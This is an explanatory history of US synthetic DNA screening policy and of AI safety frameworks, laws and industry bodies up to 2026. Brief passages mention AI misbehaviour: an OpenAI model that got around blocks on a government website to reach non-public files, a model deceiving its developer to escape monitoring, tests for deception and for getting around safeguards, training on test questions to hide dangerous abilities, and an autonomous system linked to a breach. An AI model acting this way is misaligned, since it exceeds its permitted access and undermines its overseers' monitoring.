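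A laboratory buys synthetic DNA by sending a company the sequence it wants. The company builds the molecule chemically and ships it. Products range from short single strands, called oligonucleotides, to whole genes, which come as double-stranded DNA. Some laboratories instead make their own DNA with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser.

In 2002 researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, meant the study as a warning about biological weapons, according to a history by RAND researchers, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). American law already restricted who could hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, but DNA companies had no general duty to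 screen their orders.

Companies that screen orders make two checks. Sequence screening compares the order with the DNA of known pathogens and toxins. Customer screening establishes who the buyer is and, if an order raises concern, whether they have a legitimate use for it.

### The first consortium

Blue Heron Biotechnology, in Washington State, was among the first companies to screen DNA orders, and it tested screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. It formed a consortium with six other firms in the summer of 2006, shortly after a *Guardian* reporter had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

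The founders wanted to prevent misuse and to have some influence over the law. In 2004 Congress had outlawed making the smallpox virus without permission, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The legal definition was so broad that it arguably covered the related virus used in smallpox vaccine. Companies worried that by filling an innocent order they might help someone commit a serious crime.

The consortium worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, which was ready in October 2007. But the consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

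The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, had already proposed stronger measures in December 2006, recommending compulsory common standards for screening and making federal research funding conditional on using companies that met them. A working group of federal agencies preferred voluntary guidelines, because they would be easier to update and would not need a new regulator. The government did not adopt the funding condition until 2024.

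### Rival codes in 2009

Five German firms had founded another group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in April 2007. Under its draft code of conduct, software would compare each order with a public database of DNA sequences, and a human expert would examine any worrying match. If the expert confirmed the match, the company would investigate the customer before filling the order.

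In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of California, proposed a fully automatic check against a list of dangerous sequences. It would have been faster and cheaper than using human experts, but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms were already doing more than this, and *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". By September the two companies had withdrawn their plan.

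The IASB finished its code on November 3 at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its members pledged to adopt it, but the other companies there said only that they were assessing it. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* quotes John Mulligan of Blue Heron: "It is hard to get competing companies to agree on anything." He expected the companies to end up doing the same thing even if they did not all sign the same document.

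On November 19, Blue Heron, GeneArt, DNA2.0, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its Harmonized Screening Protocol closely resembled the IASB code and included review by human experts, an expensive step that GeneArt and DNA2.0 had tried to avoid four months earlier. The stricter code had come first and made the cheaper one look inadequate, so competition between codes did not lower standards, as it could have.

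The IGSC became the main industry body. *Screening State of Play*, a 2024 study of suppliers' practices, describes companies as having governed themselves through it. Its size probably helped, although the usual figure for its market share is weak. The founding announcement, published in Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009), put the five founders' share of global gene synthesis capacity at about 80 percent, "according to the companies". The trade publication GEN reported this as 80 percent of all synthesised genes, and European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) reported it as 80 percent of the synthetic DNA market.

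The 80 percent figure came from the companies themselves, and shares of capacity, output and sales can differ. Genes were also only a small part of the synthetic DNA market at the time, since most suppliers sold oligonucleotides. The more recent *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, says only that the consortium has "the majority" of the world's capacity. Even if 80 percent were accurate, it would be less reassuring than it sounds, because screening is meant to catch a very rare dangerous order, and members cannot check orders that go to other companies.

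### The health department's guidance

Eight days after the IGSC's announcement, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). It issued the final version in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal review, calls it the first national guidance of its kind in the world. The companies' protocol and the government's guidance had much in common:

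| | IGSC protocol, 2009 | HHS guidance, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should follow it | Member companies | All suppliers of double-stranded DNA |
| Customers | All give their institution and contact details, and the company checks names against national databases. Buyers of controlled sequences must also explain the intended use | The company verifies every customer's identity, looks for specified warning signs, and follows up if it finds one |
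| Sequences | Every gene order, checked against a database of regulated pathogens and a public database | Every order for double-stranded DNA, checked for select agents and, if going abroad, for export-controlled organisms |
| Worrying matches | A human expert accepts the order, asks for more checks on the customer, or rejects it | The company asks about the intended use, and consults the government if it still has doubts |
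| Records | Kept for eight years | Kept for eight years |
| Legal force | None | None |

HHS chose eight years because prosecutors have that long to bring a charge of illegally possessing a biological agent.

The companies announced the first version of their protocol before HHS had published even a draft of its guidance. HHS acknowledged that it had taken existing industry protocols into account, and the IGSC found the draft largely consistent with its own rules. The guidance then influenced the second version of the protocol, from 2017. Later writers sometimes describe the protocol as a way of carrying out the guidance. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, for example, presents it as extra practical detail for companies following the guidance. That description fits the 2017 version but not the first.

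*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of the debate over synthetic biology, calls the government's recommendations "weaker and narrower" than the companies' own. Some people in the industry also thought HHS had set a lower standard than firms already met. These criticisms are fair about sequence screening, but HHS asked companies to do more than the IGSC did to identify suspicious customers.

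HHS limited its list to organisms that the law already controlled because it would have been odd to restrict the DNA of a microbe that anyone could legally buy whole. Some commenters wanted a longer list, but HHS replied that nobody had objective criteria for making one. A National Academies study had found that scientists could not yet reliably predict from a sequence whether an organism would be dangerous.

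A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that most companies were following the guidance voluntarily. It also noted that federally funded scientists made up a very large share of American customers, so a rule about which companies they could buy from would give companies a strong incentive to comply.

### From advice to a funding condition

Federal agencies had chosen guidelines partly because they would be easy to change, yet HHS took 13 years to revise them. Meanwhile, the IGSC updated its protocol in 2017 and 2020. The Federal Register (2023) explains that biologists could by then easily convert one type of nucleic acid to another, such as DNA to RNA, and that benchtop machines were becoming common. HHS therefore extended its guidance to all synthetic nucleic acids. The new guidance, which was still voluntary, also advised companies to look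 for harmful sequences from organisms that were not on the official lists.

Later that month, President Biden's executive order on AI began the change that the advisory board had wanted in 2006. According to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the emergency preparedness office in HHS, the White House science office published a framework on April 29, 2024, that made screening a funding condition. Scientists with federal life sciences money could buy synthetic nucleic acids, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed the framework.

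The government still did little checking itself. Suppliers declared that they complied, and customers had to look for that declaration. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, customers' duties were to begin on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework in Executive Order 14292.

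Epstein and colleagues describe the order as revoking the 2024 requirements and leaving the future of screening uncertain, but NIH kept its own version of the requirements in force. In June 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) set out a consortium of engineering biologists' proposal that the replacement use grant terms to require scientists, from January 2026, to use suppliers whose sequence screening had passed an independent test. The White House missed its own deadline by 15 months but eventually adopted independent testing.

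### The rules in December 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, another funding condition, with stronger checks and penalties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will test screening systems and set standards for them. According to CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS will keep a public list of approved suppliers with help from the Department of Agriculture.

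To get on the list, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through a system that NIST has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep records for at least eight years, the same period as in 2009. A benchtop machine may run a job only if a verified system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

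The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger screening, describes the penalties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. NIH has rarely been willing to penalise universities, so it's unclear how often agencies will use this power.

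Most of the policy is not yet in effect. NIH grantees have until July 13, 2027, to start buying synthetic nucleic acids from approved suppliers, and until October 11, 2027, to do the same for benchtop machines. Until then, they must follow the NIH rules based on the 2024 framework, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes for its researchers.

Executive Order 14292 also led to a separate policy on July 20, 2026, which covers experiments rather than DNA sales. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy bans federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could give a biological agent certain hazardous properties and seriously harm society. It also bans support for research involving countries or institutions "of concern". Agencies had 120 days to publish instructions. Until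 its own requirements are ready, NIH is keeping on hold any projects that may fall under the ban. NIH's planned replacement for its recombinant DNA Guidelines is a third, separate measure.

These policies all depend on federal money. A company that sells only to privately funded customers does not have to screen, though it must still obey criminal law and the controls on select agents and exports. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could change this, but neither had passed by mid-November. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law that covers every supplier, including those selling to foreign customers.

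*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have similar efforts under way. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want access to the American market.

### Why companies asked for binding rules

Screening is a collective action problem because companies that skip it can charge less. A company that screens pays for software and for experts to investigate flagged orders, and its legitimate customers may have to wait. DNA has also become much cheaper, so each order brings in less revenue to pay for an expert's time. According to the new policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with others that leave out safeguards.

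Major American synthesis companies have therefore endorsed a law for the whole US market. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece published in The Scientist by one company, calls for national standards, oversight and "real consequences" for suppliers that ignore them. On June 3, 2026, GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* asked Congress to make both practices compulsory. Its signers were a much wider group that included scientists, former White House officials and the heads of major AI companies.

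Companies that already screen would gain if the law imposed the same costs on everyone else. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks, but AEI's *Competitive Compliance* argues that uniform standards would help prevent it. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that a mandate could simply codify what responsible firms already do.

That last argument doesn't resolve the worry about capture, because existing practice may suit large firms better than small ones. Free screening tools are a better response. SecureDNA, which began at the MIT Media Lab, and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, both offer them. A new company no longer has to build its own, though it would still have to pay people to follow up flagged orders.

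### Cost and rigidity

In 2010 Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University praised the HHS guidance as cheap and adaptable, and advised against stricter oversight. The smallpox law of 2004 supports her caution. Congress put a technical definition into a criminal statute, and within two years the government's own biosecurity advisers wanted the law repealed. But voluntary guidance can also become outdated, and HHS did not revise its guidance for 13 years.

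Congress could reduce the problem by passing a statute that requires screening but leaves the details to an agency. Under NTI's plan, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules within a year and review them every two years, while NIST would test the screening systems. An agency could then update the list of dangerous sequences without waiting for Congress to vote. A statute would also last longer than the present policy, which a future president can replace as easily as Trump replaced Biden's.

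Cost is harder to judge before the system is running. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, set a 2030 goal of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain. Their target isn't comparable with the IGSC's old 80 percent figure, because theirs counts companies and the IGSC's measured capacity.

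*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, gives several biologists' views of the new policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes it and hopes companies will now screen all their customers, but he expects a lot of extra work for university biosafety officers. Gronvall now considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Drew Endy of Stanford sees real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening, but worries that NIST has too little time and no certain funding. The White House made NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and the first purchasing deadline is in July 2027.

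## AI safety frameworks and the laws that adopted them, 2017 to 2026

AI companies, like DNA synthesis companies, wrote safety rules for themselves before any government required them to. The European Union, California and New York have since given those rules some legal force. All three still let the company that builds a model make the most important decisions, such as how dangerous the model must be before it needs extra safeguards.

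### A second Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs, lawyers and philosophers to the conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. They produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues. One is that developers should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Thousands of people later signed the list.

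Unlike the biologists' rules of 1975, the AI principles had no tests or limits that anyone could check, and no agency was waiting to adopt them.

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the institute copied the worst features of the original Asilomar. In their view, it used an invitation-only meeting to promote longtermism (which gives great weight to protecting people in the distant future), kept the public out, and strengthened industry's control over AI policy. They also find many of the principles vague, such as one that calls for AI to benefit as many people as possible but does not specify how.

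Critics are right that the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles were vague, and the organisers had been warned about the format. In 2000 many organisers of the original 1975 Asilomar conference met again, and the participants agreed that its model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because so many scientists now had a commercial interest in the outcome. Many AI researchers had the same conflict of interest in 2017. It is harder to show that non-binding principles gave companies more control. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 meeting, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, and no leading company did.

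### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

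Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on shared safety practices. By April 2026, according to Thomas, every major frontier company except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. The Forum has no legal power over its members, and no company has to join.

Companies also began publishing frontier safety frameworks, in which they say what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

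That same month, companies at a summit in Seoul promised governments to publish such frameworks. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, counts 20 signatories. Each company would choose its own thresholds, and nobody could punish a company for ignoring them.

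### From a test to a safeguard

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes a process much like the ones in companies' own frameworks. (The Future of Life Institute hosts a copy of the relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*.) Applied to this example, the steps are:

1. The company describes how the harm might happen. A model might, for instance, guide someone with no training through growing a dangerous virus.
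2. It tests the model. It can ask expert-level questions, or compare how well people do at related tasks with and without the model's help.
3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance. Each tier describes a measurable level of capability, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do.
4. It allows a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can find ways around safeguards.
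5. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, block harmful answers, or give only vetted users access. It also has to protect the weights from theft.
6. It assesses the risk again, and goes ahead only if it considers what remains acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

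Anthropic relied on a margin of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for biological and similar weapons because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold that required them. The decision was cautious, but Anthropic had set the threshold and judged the results itself, whereas the 1976 NIH Guidelines did not let biologists both set the rules and judge their own experiments.

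### The European code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms those models could cause. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to do so. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and they spent nine months revising the text using comments from companies and civil society.

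Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, while other companies have to show it some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

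The drafters took the framework, the tiers and the rule about when to stop from existing company practice and the Seoul commitments. They added duties that signatories owe to the state. A signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, its complete framework within five business days of confirming it. It must normally also submit a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable by the time that model goes on the market. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see some of the evidence directly.

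Companies must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The drafters thought European protection for whistleblowers was still inadequate and wanted the AI Office to set up its own whistleblower channel.

Companies still define their own tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, but they have to justify those choices to an agency that can disagree. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

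The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. The drafters recommended increasing its safety unit to 100 staff. They also wrote the chapter for roughly five to 15 companies, and warned that the Act's test could soon cover hundreds of models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a figure the Commission can change.

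### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, went well beyond what companies were already doing. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that supplied computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The next bill, SB 53, was designed to put their report into practice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill's approach "very light-touch".

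Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Legislators openly took the idea from industry. In the law's text, which appears in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they found that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were telling the public enough.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including their thresholds, safeguards, use of outside testers and protection of unreleased weights.

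Large developers must also comply with their own frameworks. A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, although only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The state therefore made companies' promises about their own conduct legally binding without writing a safety standard.

The legislature added several duties that don't depend on what a company has promised:

- A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
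- It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- It must not retaliate against employees responsible for managing such risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers also have to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.
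- Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including ones the public has never seen.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify companies, though it will still give outsiders more information than INPO gives them about American nuclear plants.

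Companies keep control over almost everything technical, including the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and no official can stop a release. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 and then removed it. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. A $1 million fine is also small for companies that, as Thomas points out, spend billions on computing power.

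SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The National Law Review expects the law's scope to change, because a state department must review the definitions every year. But the department can only recommend changes, so legislators would have to amend the figure of 10²⁶, as Parliament would have to amend the 14-day limit on embryo research.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred a company from releasing a model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court might have had to decide whether a release was safe enough. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for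 Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now repeats California's finding about industry best practice almost word for word.

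New York kept some differences from California's law. Companies must describe their frameworks "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the law, and large developers will pay its costs, much as brokerage firms pay for FINRA. The department can write further rules, which California's emergency office has little power to do. If the department uses this power, New York could end up with the stricter law without another vote in the legislature.

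A large developer will also need to file a statement with the office before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement works more like a register than a licence, because the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts but not the model's safety.

The three texts compare as follows:

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
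| Taken from companies | Frameworks, risk tiers, tests and safeguards | The same | The same |
| Who sees the framework | The AI Office gets the full text, and the public may get only a summary | The public, with some redactions | The public, with some redactions |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
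| Whistleblowers | Treats non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy company | Bans retaliation against staff who manage these risks | No specific protection |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Left to companies | Where to set the tiers and what risk to accept, subject to review | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and the decision to release | The same as California, unless the department adds rules |
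| Position in early December 2026 | In use, with Commission enforcement powers since August | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies helped bring about this result. Anthropic, for example, published a model framework for legislators to use in 2025, which CSIS rates among the least demanding of the nine texts it compared. The state laws go further than Anthropic's proposal in some respects, such as by covering the protection of model weights.

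### Anthropic withdraws a commitment

Early in 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its framework, which was to hold back new models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. Thomas quotes the company as explaining that, with AI advancing so fast, unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the same collective action problem that Leo Szilard faced in 1939.

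Anthropic could have kept the promise and accepted losing some customers and investors, so Thomas goes too far in thinking that competition left it no choice. But other companies were under similar pressure, and Thomas notes that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety tests before release.

SB 53 was already in force, but it would not have prevented the change. A large developer must follow its framework but can rewrite it. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic would have broken the law if it had ignored its promise while the promise was still in the framework, but it could avoid that by changing the text first. The RAISE Act has the same 30-day rule.

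The European code would have made this harder. Anthropic signed it, and signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, with no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. A signatory can revise its criteria, but it must keep its framework up to the state of the art, record how and why it changed, and show the AI Office the result. The Office could then object. A company could still drop a specific promise and satisfy the code if it persuaded the Office that its new approach kept the risks acceptable.

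The American laws may also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer risks a fine whenever it falls short of its own framework, so a vague framework carries less legal risk than a strict one. Publication partly counters this, because employees, customers and journalists can compare the frameworks and notice when a company weakens its rules. But the laws don't remove the disadvantage that Anthropic complained about, because they don't hold its competitors to the same standard.

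Illinois has since gone further than California and New York. In 2026 it became the first state to require annual third-party audits of large developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, according to *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026). Audits should make it harder for a company to break its framework unnoticed, but they would do less to stop a company from openly weakening it.

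### Washington and the state laws

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 called for a task force of government lawyers to challenge them in court, and the attorney general created the task force in a January memo, the US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over its AI law, the only state law the order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Colorado law mainly concerns discrimination by automated systems, so a ruling against it would not necessarily affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

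An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the block could cover all three state laws on frontier developers. The draft would replace the blocked laws with federal rules, including compulsory outside audits.

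In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would have made AI companies legally responsible for taking care to avoid harm, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these measures appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

California and New York prepared for federal rules. Both states let a company meet its duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. California's SB 53 also has an explicit clause that makes it inapplicable wherever federal law overrides it.

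Federal officials have also shown that they can restrict a model without any of these laws. On June 12, 2026, they used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Mythos had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Beier and MacCarthy call this power a "kill switch" and want Congress to hold it to the same published standards as the rest of AI regulation. They have a point, because a company can work out from SB 53 what it has to do, but it can't plan for an order based on unpublished criteria.

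### Australia's proposal

In Australia, an incident preceded the law. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model that was researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a government website and reached files that were not public. The government found that the files held only aggregate statistics and no personal details. Nobody was hurt, so California's law would probably not have required a report, unless the model had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

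On November 10 the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including that it consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. It also announced a separate plan for frontier AI companies, which EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) describes. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and release;
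- manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- comply with standards that change as the technology does.

A dedicated regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government has not said how large they would be. When it announced the plan, it had no date for introducing a bill.

Most of these duties resemble ones in Europe or the United States. The last duty could matter most, because a company would have to meet an outside standard even after weakening its own framework. Whether that would have stopped a change like Anthropic's depends on who writes the standards and how strict they are. The government has promised more details only after further consultation.

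## AI companies' pauses, pledges and planned standards body in 2026

In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed a body to test every frontier model before release. AI companies would pay for most of it and the US government would oversee it. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up such a body without the government. The same companies signed a safety pledge at the White House and helped King Charles draw up principles. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own work, but none of these measures had legal force.

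### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, took FINRA as his model. His standards body would work like this:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and a score on each. A model that reaches those scores counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not anyone can download it.
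2. At first, developers voluntarily share such models with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. It also looks for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
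5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.

California and the EU base their rules' coverage of models on the amount of computing used in training. Hassabis's benchmarks would track danger more closely, because a model trained with little computing can be very capable. But nobody would know whether a model was covered until it was tested, and a developer wanting to avoid the rules would have a reason to get a low score. Hassabis expects the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" to encourage developers to seek high scores.

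Developers would initially help the standards body write its tests. Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests later, because a company that knows the questions can train its model on them. A model trained on a safety test's questions could stop showing a dangerous ability on them but still show it elsewhere.

Hassabis's proposal would encourage good security inside the companies, but it would require a test only when a model was about to go on the market. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before selling them, and a model can do damage in that time.

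### How the government dropped out

Demis Hassabis described his talks with the Trump administration as very positive and said he hoped the body would be running "before year-end" (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Officials had already improvised regulation twice that summer, over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and some privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach would not work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also broadly agreed with Hassabis that outsiders should test frontier models before release. On July 17, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described support for the idea as growing.

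A draft executive order stalled because it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

On September 12, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a shared standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

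On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies now planned to launch the standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The report relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI had already confirmed the basic idea.

The plan keeps FINRA's name in circulation but leaves out the features that give FINRA its power:

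| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July | Standards Authority plan, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Who has to take part | Every brokerage firm that deals with the public | Nobody at first, then every developer releasing a frontier model in the US | Apparently nobody |
| Main work | Writing rules, examining firms, punishing violations | Testing models before release | Standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certification of outside auditors |
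| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion from the industry | Exclusion of a model from the US market, once testing is compulsory | Not yet announced |

Stan reported that the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The companies do not appear to have announced a leader, a launch date or any penalties by early December.

### "Morally binding"

Five days after news of the Standards Authority, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump, who likes to call AI "super intelligence", published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

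Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes most of what the commitment's four points cover. Companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff in charge enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised independent audits and a board-level committee to review internal reports on how well the controls work.

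The part about staff was clearly relevant to OpenAI. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that the company had ignored employees' worries about its models' cybersecurity months before a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the breach. The plaintiffs argue that the company is responsible even if its system acted autonomously.

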